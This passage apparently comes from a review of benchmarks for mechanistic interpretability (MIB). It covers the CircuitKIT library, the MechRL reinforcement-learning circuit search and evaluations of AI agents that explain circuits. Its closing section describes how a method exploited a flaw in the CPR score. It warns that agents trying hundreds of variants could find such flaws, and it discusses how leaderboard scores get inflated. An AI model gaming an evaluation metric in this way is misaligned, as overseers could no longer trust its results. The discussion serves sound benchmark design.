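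CircuitKIT could make new benchmark tasks easier to create. Seth and colleagues say that circuit discovery has mostly stayed on a few standard tasks because matched pairs of prompts are hard to write. Their library uses templates to build the pairs from a user's own data, and two of its methods need no counterfactual. However, its common format records scores for nodes or neurons, while the highest-scoring entries on MIB choose edges.

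The CircuitKIT paper describes MIB as a fixed-dataset benchmark and presents its own library as more flexible. But if every group tests its methods on its own data, nobody can compare the results, which is the problem MIB was designed to solve. CircuitKIT is better seen as a way to produce tasks and entries for a shared benchmark than as a replacement for one.

### How well agents analyse circuits

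AI agents could reduce the work of producing benchmark entries and help write and check the tests. So far, researchers have automated finding circuits and explaining them as separate tasks.

*MechRL* trains a small network to do the search by trial and error. It starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. The reward for a step is the change in

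w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where *k* is the number of edges left, *K* is 3,000, *f* is faithfulness and τ is a target for it. The weight λ is much larger than *w*, so smaller circuits earn a reward only while they stay close to the target.

One network was trained on 12 variants of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, and then worked on seven new tasks without further training. For the six tasks where earlier studies had listed circuit components, its circuits contained most or all of them. The network started from EAP-IG's ranking of edges, but between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not have been in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG. Deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks in this test.

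ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of ten tasks. The network needs about 2,500 runs of the model per task, while ACDC needed about 8,300 on average. But training the network took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to handle roughly 100 tasks before it saved any computation. Extra training on each new task gives better circuits but takes about 40,000 runs, far more than ACDC needs.

Other researchers give a language model a known circuit and ask it to explain the components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 proposes hypotheses about a component, chooses experiments, and revises its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations of six published circuits matched the human ones fairly well, but letting it design its own experiments brought no consistent gain over having the same model read a fixed set of results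 once.

The agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with the published account. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose points on a benchmark that uses published explanations as its answer key. The paper proposes checking explanations without an answer key, by testing whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another.

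Planted circuits avoid memorised answers and doubtful labels. Khan and colleagues found that the best agent correctly described the overall task for 83% of their 84 planted circuits, but its explanations of single components were much weaker. The agents were usually good at forming a hypothesis and worse at testing it. Only 52% of the code that GPT-5.4 wrote ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude also correctly explained eight of the ten components in a circuit from a normally trained model, Llama-3-8B, that adds three numbers. Newer models have been released since both studies, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

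### What cheap entries would do to a leaderboard

Agents that can write code, run a discovery method and adjust its settings could solve the shortage of entrants, and would also make tuning much faster. A limit of two submissions per user per week does little to stop someone with many accounts, and the ranking depends more on luck when there are many entries.

If 100 equally good entries each have an 80% chance of keeping the right answer on any prompt, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 93% on average on 50 private prompts and about 83% on 1,000. Real entries tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, which reduces this inflation of the top score, but scores on MIB's 50 colour questions would still be the first to become unreliable.

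To fix this, organisers could close a round of entries and score the leading ones once on prompts that have never been used for scoring. A lucky entry's score would then fall back to about 80%. This would take fairly little work, because the templates for IOI and the colour questions make new prompts easy to generate, and the organisers already have the circuits.

Fresh prompts wouldn't expose an entry that exploits the formula, because a circuit that overshoots on old prompts will usually overshoot on new ones too. The organisers would have to change the score, and they may have less time to do so in future. A method made the flaw in CPR decisive 17 months after MIB was published. Agents that try hundreds of variants a day would probably find the next flaw sooner.
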